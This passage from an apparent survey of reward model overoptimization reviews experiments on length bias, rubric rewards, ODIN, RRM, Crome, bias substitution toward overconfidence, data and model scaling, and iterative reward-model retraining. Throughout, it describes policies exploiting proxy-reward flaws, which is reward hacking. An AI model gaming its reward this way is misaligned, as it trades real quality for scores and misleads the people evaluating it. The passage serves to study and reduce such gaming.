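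Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, examined mathematically how much harm errors in this range can do. They assume that gold reward is evenly distributed between 0 and 1 and that proxy reward has the same distribution, so errors change only the ranking. The KL divergence then depends only on λ. Their formula gives the following gold rewards for a perfect reward model, one that reverses the ranking of the better half of responses, and one that reverses the worse half:

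| KL divergence (nats) | Correct ranking | Better half reversed | Worse half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 1.3 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3.6 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.99 |

Both flawed reward models rank 75% of pairs correctly, but only the one that reverses the better half leads to overoptimization. No score exceeds 1, so extreme scores do not contribute to the decline. These reward models are simpler than real ones because they give equally good responses the same score. A real reward model could give a terrible response the highest score even if it ranked all the good ones correctly.

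*Chasing the Tail* also describes experiments with rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria for judging a response. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that a response meets, so it can never exceed 1. GPT-4.1 wrote an initial rubric for each prompt, then refined it by looking for differences between pairs of good responses or pairs of even better, "great" responses. The researchers measured how often each kind of rubric agreed with GPT-4.1's preferences, counting ties as errors. They used responses from a stronger and a weaker model, and trained policies with GRPO:

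| Rubric | Accuracy on stronger responses | Accuracy on weaker responses | Win rate on health questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% |
| Refined with one good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% |
| Refined with one great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% |
| Refined with four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% |
| Refined with four great and diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% |

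The most informative comparison is between one good pair and one great pair. The great pair led to higher accuracy on stronger responses, slightly lower accuracy on weaker ones, and a better policy. This supports the view that errors among the best responses matter most. The final row fits this view less well, because the win rate rose while accuracy on stronger responses fell slightly. GPT-4.1 also judged the final policies, so the experiment could not reveal faults in GPT-4.1's preferences.

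In longer training runs on health and finance questions, policies trained with the initial rubrics or with rubrics refined on a single pair peaked early in win rate and then declined rapidly. With rubrics refined on four great and diverse pairs, the decline began much later. All these rewards had the same upper limit, so the limit alone did not prevent overoptimization. The difference in timing came from how the rubrics ranked responses below that limit.

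## What happens when length and other spurious features are removed

Capping a reward leaves most responses in the same order, but removing a spurious feature from it changes the order because responses no longer gain from having that feature. Researchers have tried this most often with length. If a preference for length were the whole cause of overoptimization, gold reward should stop falling once that preference is gone. If the policy starts exploiting something else instead, the preference for length was a symptom of a broader fault.

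### How much of the reward gain came from length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter policies with PPO on three kinds of preference data. They sorted responses into groups 20 tokens wide and compared the average proxy reward within each group before and after training. Responses in the same group have nearly the same length, so a gain within a group must come mostly from something else:

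| Dataset | Source of preferences | Average length in tokens | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human labelers | 100 to 230 | 2% |
| Stack | Upvotes on Stack Exchange | 203 to 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | Synthetic pairs from a language model | 59 to 94 | 27% |

The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few responses from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15%. The Stack policy started near the length limit, so it had less room to gain reward by writing more.

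Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Language models acting as simulated labelers compared the results with the starting policy's responses:

| Method | Win rate, WebGPT | Win rate, Stack | Win rate, RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with the length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
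| PPO with the length formula, no KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Longest of eight ordinary samples | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The length formula did about as well as the learned reward model. A preference for length among the simulated labelers may explain part of this result, but not all of it. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight samples were longer than responses from the policy trained on the formula, yet they won less often, so training for length must have changed the content too. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to write more descriptive answers to reach the target length.

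A length reward without a sensible target can do much more harm. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained a policy on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward for citations, legal terms and length. The reward increased with length up to about 308 words, more than would fit within the limit of 256 tokens. Responses grew until they reached the limit, which left no room for the required answer line. The share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 11%, and accuracy fell from 50% to 7%. But the researchers wrote this reward by hand, so the result is no evidence about why learned reward models favor length.

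### Separate scores for length and quality

In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tried to remove length from the reward model itself. Their model has two output layers on one network, one for a quality score and one for a length score. Training uses their sum as the score in the Bradley–Terry formula.

That alone would leave the split between the scores arbitrary, so Chen and colleagues add two terms to the loss. One rewards correlation between the length score and the number of tokens, and penalizes any correlation, positive or negative, between the quality score and the number of tokens. The other pushes the two layers' weight vectors toward a right angle, so that they use different parts of the network's representation. Training could satisfy the quality layer's part of both terms by shrinking that layer's weights to zero, so the method also normalizes the weights. After training,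 developers discard the length score and optimize the policy against the quality score.

With ODIN, the rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to about 0.01, while accuracy on held-out pairs fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. GPT-4 also rated policies trained against ODIN higher than other policies whose responses had the same average length, when that average was at least 210 tokens. Eight students who compared responses from policies of similar average length also preferred those from the policies trained against ODIN.

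Even so, some preference for length remained. Labelers preferred the longer response in 66% of the test pairs. The ordinary reward model ranked 87% of those pairs correctly but only 39% of the others, so it scored the longer response higher in about 78% of all pairs. ODIN's accuracies were 82% and 45%, so it scored the longer response higher in about 73% of all pairs, which is still above the labelers' 66%.

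The correlation could vanish while this preference remained because ODIN's training term compares responses to different prompts, whereas a labeler compares responses to the same prompt. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) warn in *One Bias After Another* that a length correction that works across a pool of prompts may not work when best-of-n chooses among responses to a single prompt.

### Overoptimization with a length penalty

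ODIN's evaluation compared policies at equal length, so it could not show whether gold reward still falls at high KL divergence. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They used DPO and two similar methods to train policies to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones. With all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased.

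They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with a length penalty. The penalty changed the win rate at each KL divergence, but the win rate still rose and then fell. The researchers think the penalty may even have made overoptimization worse. At low divergences, the penalized policy did worse than the ordinary one, although it did better after an adjustment for length.

Rafailov and colleagues also fitted a straight line to predict each policy's log ratio log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), which acts as an implicit reward in these methods, from response length. Length explained more of the variation in smaller models, which also overoptimized sooner. This fits the idea that length causes the decline. But length also explained more of the variation at small KL divergences, where win rates had not yet fallen. If length were the only cause, one would expect the opposite. Still, the share of variation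 that length explains could fall while its total effect grows, if other changes grow faster.

These results are evidence against the idea that length alone explains overoptimization, but they cover only one penalty and one model size. GPT-4 may also favor longer summaries, which would lower the penalized policy's win rate. The experiment also had no separate reward model, so it can't show how a learned reward model would behave without a preference for length.

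### Exploitation of other features

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with GRPO against a learned reward model, and subtracted zero, four or eight points from the reward for every 100 tokens. The penalty shortened responses as intended, but it also made the policy express more confidence and answer fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy both stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty must have caused the change.

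The policy may have shifted to confident wording because reward models tend to overvalue it. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, including the one in this experiment, and all five preferred a direct wrong answer to the same answer with a hedge. Adding a hedge to the correct answer lowered their accuracy by an average of 22.6%. This agreement fits the shared-error account better than the idea that each reward model makes its own errors, although three of the five shared a training procedure.

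The length penalty could also have caused the overconfidence on its own. At eight points per 100 tokens, dropping a ten-token hedge gains 0.8 points even if the reward model scores hedged and confident answers equally. Short answers also leave less room to work out a fact. Training a policy on the length penalty alone would show how much of the overconfidence comes from the penalty.

Some movement toward other features is likely whenever developers remove one and then optimize just as far. Suppose that quality, length and confidence are independent and normally distributed among the reference policy's responses, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that:

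proxy reward = quality + length + 0.5 × confidence

The best policy under a KL penalty raises the average of each feature in proportion to its weight. At a divergence of 2 nats, the increases in standard deviations are:

| Proxy reward | Quality | Length | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three features | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Length removed | 1.79 | 0 | 0.89 |

If the divergence is held fixed, removing length lets the policy use all of it on the remaining features, so quality and confidence both rise by a third. The responses improve overall only if the gain in quality outweighs the harm from the extra confidence. If developers instead hold the penalty strength λ fixed, quality and confidence don't change, because the features are independent. When features are correlated, removing one can change the others even at the same λ.

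Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful correction, a shift to another bias and an overcorrection can all produce identical results on a benchmark of fixed responses, even if the testers know the true reward of every response. This is because the outcome depends on what the newly optimized policy writes, and those responses aren't in the benchmark. They therefore recommend measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in the optimized policy's own responses. They reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias, and none reported enough evidence to show that a method had removed a bias without shifting it or overcorrecting.

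### Training pairs that target many features

A length penalty works only against a bias that developers already know about. *BiasReducer* (2026) points out the same limitation in methods that edit a trained reward model. Training on extra pairs can avoid it. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, build these pairs by combining prompts with responses to other prompts. Suppose that a dataset contains questions about baking bread and filing taxes, and that the preferred answer to each uses bold type. For the bread question, the training pairs would include:

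| Response A | Response B | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Bread answer, bold | Bread answer, plain | A wins |
| Bread answer, plain | Tax answer, bold | A wins |
| Tax answer, bold | Tax answer, plain | Tie |

The first pair comes from the original data, and a reward model could predict its label from the bold type alone. In the second pair, the plain response wins because it answers the question. From the third pair, the reward model learns that bold type adds no value to an irrelevant answer. The same pairs also discourage preferences for length, emojis or stock phrases, without anyone having to list these features in advance.

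Liu and colleagues tested this by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred responses in the training data. When best-of-n chose among responses with and without this phrase, their reward model was less likely than an ordinary one to favor the phrase. They also trained policies with DPO on preferences from three reward models. On AlpacaEval 2, the win rates against GPT-4 were:

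| Reward model | Win rate adjusted for length | Unadjusted win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
| ODIN | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 |
| RRM | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |

ODIN, which removes only length, achieved about three quarters of RRM's improvement by the adjusted measure but made the policy worse by the unadjusted one. The apparent benefit of removing length therefore depends on how much of the judge's preference for longer answers one considers a mistake.

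RRM may improve results mainly by training the reward model to give more weight to relevance, rather than to ignore spurious features. Leaving out the tied pairs lowered the adjusted win rate only to 51.7%, so most of the improvement came from the pairs in which a relevant answer beats an irrelevant one.

The method also misses spurious features that depend on the prompt. Flattery often means agreeing with an opinion in the user's question, so a flattering answer no longer flatters when paired with a different question. The reward model therefore learns nothing about flattery in its original context from a tie between two such answers. The method may also discard some real quality, since a sound calculation is still sound under an unrelated question. This might be one reason accuracy on reasoning tasks fell from 94.6% to 90.6%, although average accuracy across the benchmark rose.

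*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) contrasts RRM, which weakens spurious features, with methods that strengthen the features that ought to matter. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) describe one such method, Crome, in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. Its training has two stages. A language model first lists the qualities that make an answer to a question good, such as accuracy or clarity, then rewrites existing answers to improve or damage one of them. Each rewritten answer is paired with its original, and the better version is labeled as preferred.

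Rewriting an answer often changes other features. A clearer answer may also be longer, for example, so the reward model could learn to favor length from these pairs too. Crome therefore also pairs the two versions with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Srivastava and colleagues tried paraphrasing answers to vary only their style, but found that this can also change their quality.

To see how much sensitivity to irrelevant features remained, they tested reward models on altered versions of a benchmark. The alterations, such as paraphrases or irrelevant comments, left the meaning unchanged. In one set of experiments, accuracy was:

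| Reward model | Original benchmark | Altered benchmark | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.6% | 60.0% | 26% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 64.7% | 22% |
| Crome | 85.2% | 67.9% | 20% |

Crome had the highest accuracy on both versions, but its accuracy still fell by a fifth when only irrelevant details changed. In best-of-n sampling, its lead over the ordinary reward model grew from 14 percentage points at n = 4 to 23 at n = 32. Both this and the best-of-64 sampling in the RRM experiments are light optimization, so neither result shows whether gold reward would still fall under heavier optimization.

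### Mistaken inferences and real preferences

A reward model may favor length because it learned the wrong pattern from its training data, or because labelers prefer longer answers. WebGPT's labelers preferred the longer response in only 55.7% of pairs, but among responses to the same prompt, the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72. Singhal and colleagues found that reward models' most confident predictions usually favored the longer response, even when those predictions were wrong.

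They also removed pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often. On Stack, the correlation with length fell from 0.55 to −0.09. A policy trained against the new reward model wrote shorter responses and beat the ordinary PPO policy 57% of the time. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, so an imbalance in the labels can't have been the main source of the bias there. On WebGPT, the correlation disappeared, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, which suggests the reward model had learned little apart from length. Balancing left less training data, which may also have lowered accuracy.

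Asking people directly helps to show whether a reward model has misjudged what they prefer or has learned a flawed preference that they share. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares reward models with human judgments on length, structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. The reward models favored these features more than people did, and training on pairs designed to counter the biases reduced the gap. Such training can correct the model's misjudgments, but not flawed preferences that people share.

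Labelers are sometimes right to prefer longer answers, because those answers contain more useful information. Even a perfect reward model would then fail a test that requires zero correlation with length. Suppose that quality and length are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5. The best score that is uncorrelated with length then has a correlation of √(1 − 0.5²), or about 0.87, with quality. Choosing the best of 100 responses by this score would raise quality by 2.17 standard deviations, compared with 2.51 for a perfect reward model.

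Some newer reward models seem to have overcorrected for length bias. Fein and colleagues tested reward models on mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a concise correct answer, and a correct answer almost three times as long. An older reward model favored the long answer, but several newer ones, trained on data curated to remove length bias, were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was long. The reward model in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment belongs to this newer group, so their length penalty may have worsened an existing bias toward brevity.

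Fein and colleagues reduced both kinds of length bias by editing the reward model's internal representation. They subtracted the average vector for concise correct answers from the average for long correct ones, then removed the resulting direction from every response's vector before scoring it. This narrowed the gap between long and concise answers without lowering accuracy, and a similar edit reduced the bias against hedging. Sycophancy was harder to reduce this way, possibly because agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong.

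## How more preference data and larger reward models change the outcome

Developers can also improve a reward model without targeting particular biases, by training it on more comparisons or starting from a larger pretrained network. Under all three accounts of overoptimization, both changes might help, but the accounts differ on which errors would remain.

If overoptimization comes from noise in the reward model, more preference data and a larger reward model should both reduce the errors and raise gold reward at every KL divergence. If it comes from extrapolation, more comparisons from the same source should mostly improve accuracy on responses similar to those in the training data. A larger model might score unfamiliar responses more accurately, in which case gold reward should peak at a higher KL divergence.

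If reward models share their errors, more preference data should correct a mistaken inference, such as overvaluing length, when the new pairs include enough counterexamples. It should not correct mistakes that labelers keep making, and experiments with a gold model can't detect those mistakes.

### Larger reward models and the fitted curves

Gao and colleagues trained proxies of different sizes on the same 90,000 comparisons and found that larger ones led to higher gold reward. In their formula for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d(α − β log d), β fell steadily as the reward model grew, while a single value of α fitted every size. Even a small fall in β has a large effect on the curve. With α set to 1 for illustration, the formula gives:

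| β | KL divergence at the peak (nats) | Peak gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 20 | 1.8 |
| 0.35 | 41 | 2.2 |
| 0.30 | 106 | 3.1 |

Gao and colleagues interpret the two coefficients to mean that larger reward models extrapolate better but don't become less noisy, which is the opposite of what the noise account predicts.

However, the constant α under reinforcement learning is weak evidence for this conclusion. In the reinforcement learning formula, α is the gold reward at a divergence of one nat, where log d is zero. One nat is close to the starting point, where the paper says the formula probably fails. α also changed with reward model size under best-of-n. If α measured the noise in a reward model, it should have behaved the same way under both methods.

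The fall in β is firmer evidence because it appeared under both methods. Better extrapolation would explain it, but so would noise, if errors are largest on bad responses and larger models reduce those errors most.

Coste and colleagues saw a similar trend with size in open models. Policies changed more slowly when trained against the 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, so the researchers ran PPO for 6,000 steps instead of the usual 3,000. Comparing reward models after a fixed number of steps could therefore make a large one look more robust than it is, because the policy has changed less and had less opportunity to exploit it.

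### More comparisons from the same source

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models that Gao and colleagues trained did little better than chance, whatever their size. To check whether the smallest datasets simply allowed too few training steps, they trained some models on the same 2,000 comparisons four times. A model that always guesses has a validation loss of 0.693, and the results were:

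| Training data | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, used once | 0.686 |
| 2,000 comparisons, used four times | 0.684 |
| 8,000 comparisons, used once | 0.655 |

Repeating the data didn't change the gold reward after optimization, but using four times as much data raised it substantially. The small datasets therefore lacked information that extra training could not supply.

Above the threshold, reward models of every size improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster. Larger models did not need much less data to reach the threshold, although Gao and colleagues mention that other results inside OpenAI contradicted this. More data also reduced overoptimization, but α and β changed less regularly with the amount of data than with model size.

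Coste and colleagues found that ensembles added to the gains from both more data and larger reward models. They varied the amount of data for 44-million-parameter models and, separately, the size of models trained on the full dataset. If either change had removed the errors that differ from one reward model to another, ensembles should have lost their advantage. Even 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on comparisons for 46,000 prompts still had such errors for an ensemble to reduce. A quarter of the training labels were wrong, though, which may account for some of those errors.

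### How gold reward grows with the dataset

Aouad and colleagues measured the effect of data over a much wider range. They took 1,000 prompts from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, and formed 300 pairs of responses to each. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, then used each proxy to choose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For every proxy, they recorded the largest average gain in gold reward at any n. This peak closely followed a simple formula, where M is the number of comparisons and a and b are fitted constants:

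peak gain = a + b√(log M)

They repeated the test with a policy that weights each response by the exponential of its score, as the best policy under a KL penalty does. The table shows R², the share of the variation in peak gain that each formula explains, for four of these settings:

| Proxy parameters | Labels | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Clean | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
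| 0.6 billion | Noisy | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
| 4 billion | Clean | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results for best-of-n were almost the same. With clean labels, √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation at every proxy size. A formula using log M fit nearly as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels.

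Returns diminish quickly whether the peak grows with √(log M) or log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) only from 2.53 to 3.55. If the peak grows with √(log M), a second improvement of the same size would require about 1.2 billion comparisons. If it grows with log M, 150 million would be enough. The two formulas are almost indistinguishable over the measured range but give very different estimates of the data needed beyond it.

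Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, so the smallest one covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. They also updated the weights once per 600 comparisons, so the proxy with the least data received a single update and the one with the most received 500. The fitted formula therefore combines the effects of more labels, more varied prompts and longer training.

### A selection model with a ceiling but no decline

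The square root of log M comes from a model in which optimization is a problem of choosing among random draws. Each possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses are relevant to a given prompt. A policy has to choose a relevant response using only the results of M comparisons. If its KL divergence from an uninformed policy is at most K, its expected gain is at most:

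σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof bounds the gain in two separate ways, starting with the divergence. A general inequality about KL divergence bounds the gain by K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive number t, and the best choice of t reduces this bound to σ√(2K).

The other step is to count responses, without using the divergence. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and on average at most 2pM of those are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other response, so the policy can't do better on average than the best response it has data on. On average, the best of 2pM normal draws is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above the mean.

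If there are 300,000 comparisons and one response in a thousand is relevant, the data limit the gain to about 3.6 standard deviations, and a divergence of 6.4 nats already allows that much. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the divergence limit in proportion to log(pM), since a larger limit risks overoptimization and a smaller one leaves some of the data unused.

This explains why gold reward should level off, but not why it should fall. To show that a policy can come close to the limit, Aouad and colleagues construct a proxy that scores each response by its posterior mean, which is its expected gold reward given all the comparisons. With this proxy, any policy that relies on the comparisons has an expected gold reward equal to its expected proxy reward, so raising one raises the other.

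An ordinary reward model has no such guarantee. Suppose it gives one response a score of 4 based on very little evidence and another a score of 2 based on a great deal. Their expected gold rewards might be 0.5 and 1.8. The posterior mean would favor the second response, but the ordinary reward model would favor the first. In the selection model, gold reward can decline only if the proxy fails to discount scores that have little support. The selection model doesn't explain why a reward model would be so overconfident, though the extrapolation account describes one way this could happen.

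The close fit isn't strong evidence that the selection model is right, either. Aouad and colleagues tested their proxies only on new prompts, so none of the test responses had been part of a comparison. Taken literally, the model would predict no gain. The gains came from generalization between prompts, which the model represents only with a single number, p. The fit also uses only the peak of each curve and ignores what happened after it.

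The extrapolation and noise accounts can both produce a similar formula. A dataset of M pairs will probably miss any kind of response that makes up much less than one in 2M of the reference policy's output. A policy that produced only a kind of response with a frequency of one in 2M under the reference policy would have a KL divergence from it of about log(2M). If scores were reliable only up to that divergence, the usable divergence would grow with log M, and gold reward would grow roughly with the square root of log M.

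For the noise account, suppose that errors are independent and normal, with variance inversely proportional to the number of comparisons, M. If the error variance is 50 times the variance of the gold reward at 600 comparisons, the correlation between proxy and gold reward rises from 0.14 at 600 comparisons to 0.95 at 300,000. The gain from best-of-n at a fixed n is proportional to this correlation. Fitting a + b√(log M) to the gains at ten dataset sizes, spaced as in the experiment, gives an R² of about 0.99. We therefore can't tell from the shape of the curve which kind of error the extra data removed.

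### Held-out accuracy as a predictor of robustness

More preference data and larger reward models both lower validation loss. Gao and colleagues hypothesized that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimization, regardless of model size or amount of data. The simplest noise account would predict this, because errors would be no larger on the responses that optimization selects than on ordinary ones. Under the extrapolation account, the two models could differ in robustness, because models that score familiar responses similarly can still score unfamiliar ones differently.

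Gao and colleagues found weak evidence for the hypothesis when they compared validation loss with the gold reward from best-of-1,000 sampling. But most of their data points were averages over several training seeds, which would hide differences between individual models.

Coste and colleagues trained five 44-million-parameter reward models with different seeds. The one with the highest validation loss did not lead to overoptimization under best-of-n, while others with lower losses did. The losses varied only slightly, so this result doesn't rule out a relationship across a wider range. It does show that small differences in loss are not a reliable basis for choosing among similar reward models.

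*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found a larger discrepancy. It used language models as judges, which read two stories and choose the better one instead of scoring each. The researchers trained a gold model with 32 billion parameters on votes on Reddit stories, then used it to label pairs of human-written stories for training smaller judges. Answer-Only judges were trained to name the winner immediately, while Thinking judges were trained to write out their reasoning first. They then trained policies with online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories and learns from the judge's choices.

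Raychev and colleagues found that Thinking judges agreed with the gold model more often than Answer-Only judges did on held-out pairs of human stories, at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with an Answer-Only judge reached a higher peak Elo rating, based on the gold model's choices between stories.

The 4-billion-parameter Thinking judge shows the problem most clearly. Training raised its accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%. The policy that learned from the trained judge reached a gold rating of 803 but fell to 501 by step 460, when a policy that learned from the untrained judge was at 542. Judges saved partway through training could also produce better policies than the more accurate final versions.

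These results fit the extrapolation account, because the judges learned from human stories but had to judge a policy's stories. Another possible explanation is that the gold model favored policies that learned from judges with similar quirks, since it was itself an Answer-Only judge, trained in the same way as the smaller ones and from the same Qwen3 family. A limited follow-up with a different learned judge was inconclusive. The two kinds of judge also used different training methods, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning itself was at fault.

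With a 4-billion-parameter policy, results kept improving as Answer-Only judges got larger, even when the judges were larger than the policy. The effect of size was less regular for Thinking judges. Larger reward models can therefore help, even though held-out accuracy is an unreliable way to compare different kinds of reward models.

### Biases in larger models and datasets

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of whether more data and larger models remove biases. They trained reward models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange forums, treating the answer with more net votes as preferred. They then measured how strongly each model's choices correlated with answer length and Markdown formatting.

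Both correlations tended to fall as the models and datasets grew. The reward models seem to have learned a shortcut first and the exceptions later. Very early in training, accuracy was 82% on pairs where voters preferred the longer answer but only 57% where they preferred the shorter one. The higher figure then stayed about the same, while the lower one rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data. When the models chose the best of 256 responses, those trained on more data chose shorter ones, and the 72-billion-parameter model chose shorter ones than the 7-billion-parameter model.

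This is evidence that part of the bias toward length is a mistaken inference that ordinary data can correct. But even at the largest scale, the models' choices still correlated with length more strongly than the votes did. The votes also somewhat favored longer answers, so more votes of the same kind would still train a reward model to share that preference. We can't tell from the votes whether the longer answers deserved to be preferred.

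On tests with planted errors or irrelevant answers, loss fell steadily with more data at every model size. On questions with verifiable answers, the benefit of more data depended on size. The 72-billion-parameter model improved consistently, but the smallest model failed to generalize. More data even made the 7-billion-parameter model worse on some of the harder tests, such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. More preference data may therefore help little, or even hurt, when a model is too small to learn what makes an answer correct.

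More data did not improve agreement with the general preferences of people and AI judges. Wang, Lin and colleagues attribute some of this to differences in style. On AlpacaEval, where unadjusted scores closely tracked response length, the 72-billion-parameter model did best after only 600,000 comparisons. On Arena-Hard, which instructs the judge to value concise answers, it kept improving until about 10 million. Whether the extra data helped therefore depends on which benchmark's treatment of length one accepts. Choosing the best of 256 responses is also light optimization, with a divergence of at most 4.6 nats, so these results don't show whether gold reward would fall under stronger optimization.

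Biases from pretraining may be harder to remove. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma language models. They had each reward model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success," while the Gemma-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love." In an earlier experiment with two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, one ranked "Freedom" highest and the other ranked "Love" highest.

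Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the language models from which the reward models started. They also trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, and the difference persisted when they varied the source and amount of preference data. This shows that preference data can leave part of a reward model's values undetermined, and that pretraining then determines that part in a consistent way. It isn't direct evidence of a harmful error, because neither "Freedom" nor "Love" is a wrong answer.

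Larger models may not solve this problem. Across 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, the difference between the two families' preferences for "Freedom" and "Love" generally grew with model size. These measurements came from the language models' probabilities, not from trained reward models, so the trend might not survive preference training. If it does, moving to a larger model in the same family could strengthen an inherited bias while improving accuracy.

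Some of the experiments on scale could not have detected such a bias. Raychev and colleagues used Qwen3 for both the gold model and the smaller judges, so a preference shared by all Qwen3 models would not have counted as an error. The same was true of the GPT-3 models in Gao and colleagues' experiment. Aouad and colleagues built their gold model on Llama and their proxies on Qwen3, so their gains from extra data are harder to attribute to a shared origin.

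## Retraining the reward model on the policy's own responses

Developers can also collect new preference labels while they train the policy. They sample responses from the current policy, ask labelers to compare them, retrain the reward model with the new comparisons, and optimize the policy again. If the policy has found a kind of response that the reward model overrates, that kind of response should now appear in the reward model's training data with accurate labels.

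Retraining the reward model on the policy's own responses is the most direct test of the extrapolation account, which predicts that labels on these responses will help more than the same number of labels on the reference policy's responses. If overoptimization came from independent noise or from a mistake shared by all labelers, the new labels would have no such advantage.

### Early practice with human labelers

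Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used this loop at Anthropic because their reward models became less reliable at high scores. Among pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, the models' accuracy fell as the threshold rose. They also split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized policies against the first model. The two models gave similar scores early in training, but later the second gave lower scores.

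They attributed the falling accuracy to a lack of data on high-scoring responses, but acknowledged other possible causes. Good responses may be harder to tell apart, and two responses that both score highly usually have similar scores, which makes them harder to rank.

In each round, crowdworkers compared responses from the best policies so far. The researchers added these comparisons to the earlier ones, then trained new reward models and policies. They collected responses from several versions of the policy at once because reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses less varied.

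Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting policies to earlier ones, but the new policies also had about 20% more preference data and better training settings. To control for these differences, Bai and colleagues trained two 52-billion-parameter policies with identical settings. One used about 44,000 comparisons from their original dataset. The other used about 15,000 comparisons from each of three sources: the original dataset, best-of-n sampling, and policies from the loop. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

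This is good evidence that the source of the responses matters as well as their number, but weaker evidence that the new data worked by correcting exploits. Much of the second dataset came from better models, so the reward model also got more training in distinguishing between good responses. The two runs also used partly different prompts.

### The predicted gain from several rounds

Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d(α − β log d), to predict how much this loop should help. Suppose that developers divide the distance d, the square root of the KL divergence, into k equal rounds and retrain the reward model before each one. Each round then covers a distance of d/k and adds:

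(d/k) · (α − β log(d/k))

Adding up k rounds gives:

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The loop therefore adds β · d · log k to the gold reward. The α term doesn't change, because k rounds of α · d/k add up to α · d. Gao and colleagues interpret this to mean that retraining reduces the damage from extrapolation but not from ordinary noise.

For four rounds, log k is about 1.39. At the distance where a single round peaks, the formula predicts that four rounds reach 2.39 times the gold reward. With α = 1 and β = 0.35, for example, a single round peaks at a divergence of 41 nats with a gold reward of 2.2, while four rounds reach 5.3 at the same divergence.

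The prediction rests on two assumptions. One is that α and β stay constant from round to round, so that a retrained reward model is as reliable around the current policy as the original was around the reference policy. This is probably too optimistic. When Bai and colleagues tested their final reward model, its accuracy was 74% on comparisons from the original dataset, 70% on those from best-of-n sampling and 67% on those from the loop. A trained policy's responses are also less varied, so there is less to gain by choosing among them.

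The other assumption is that distances add up across rounds. Gao and colleagues based it on their observation that KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps when there is no KL penalty, which means d grows steadily. But a retrained reward model may send the policy in a different direction, for instance by making it abandon an exploit. The policy would then end up closer to the reference policy than the sum of the distances suggests.

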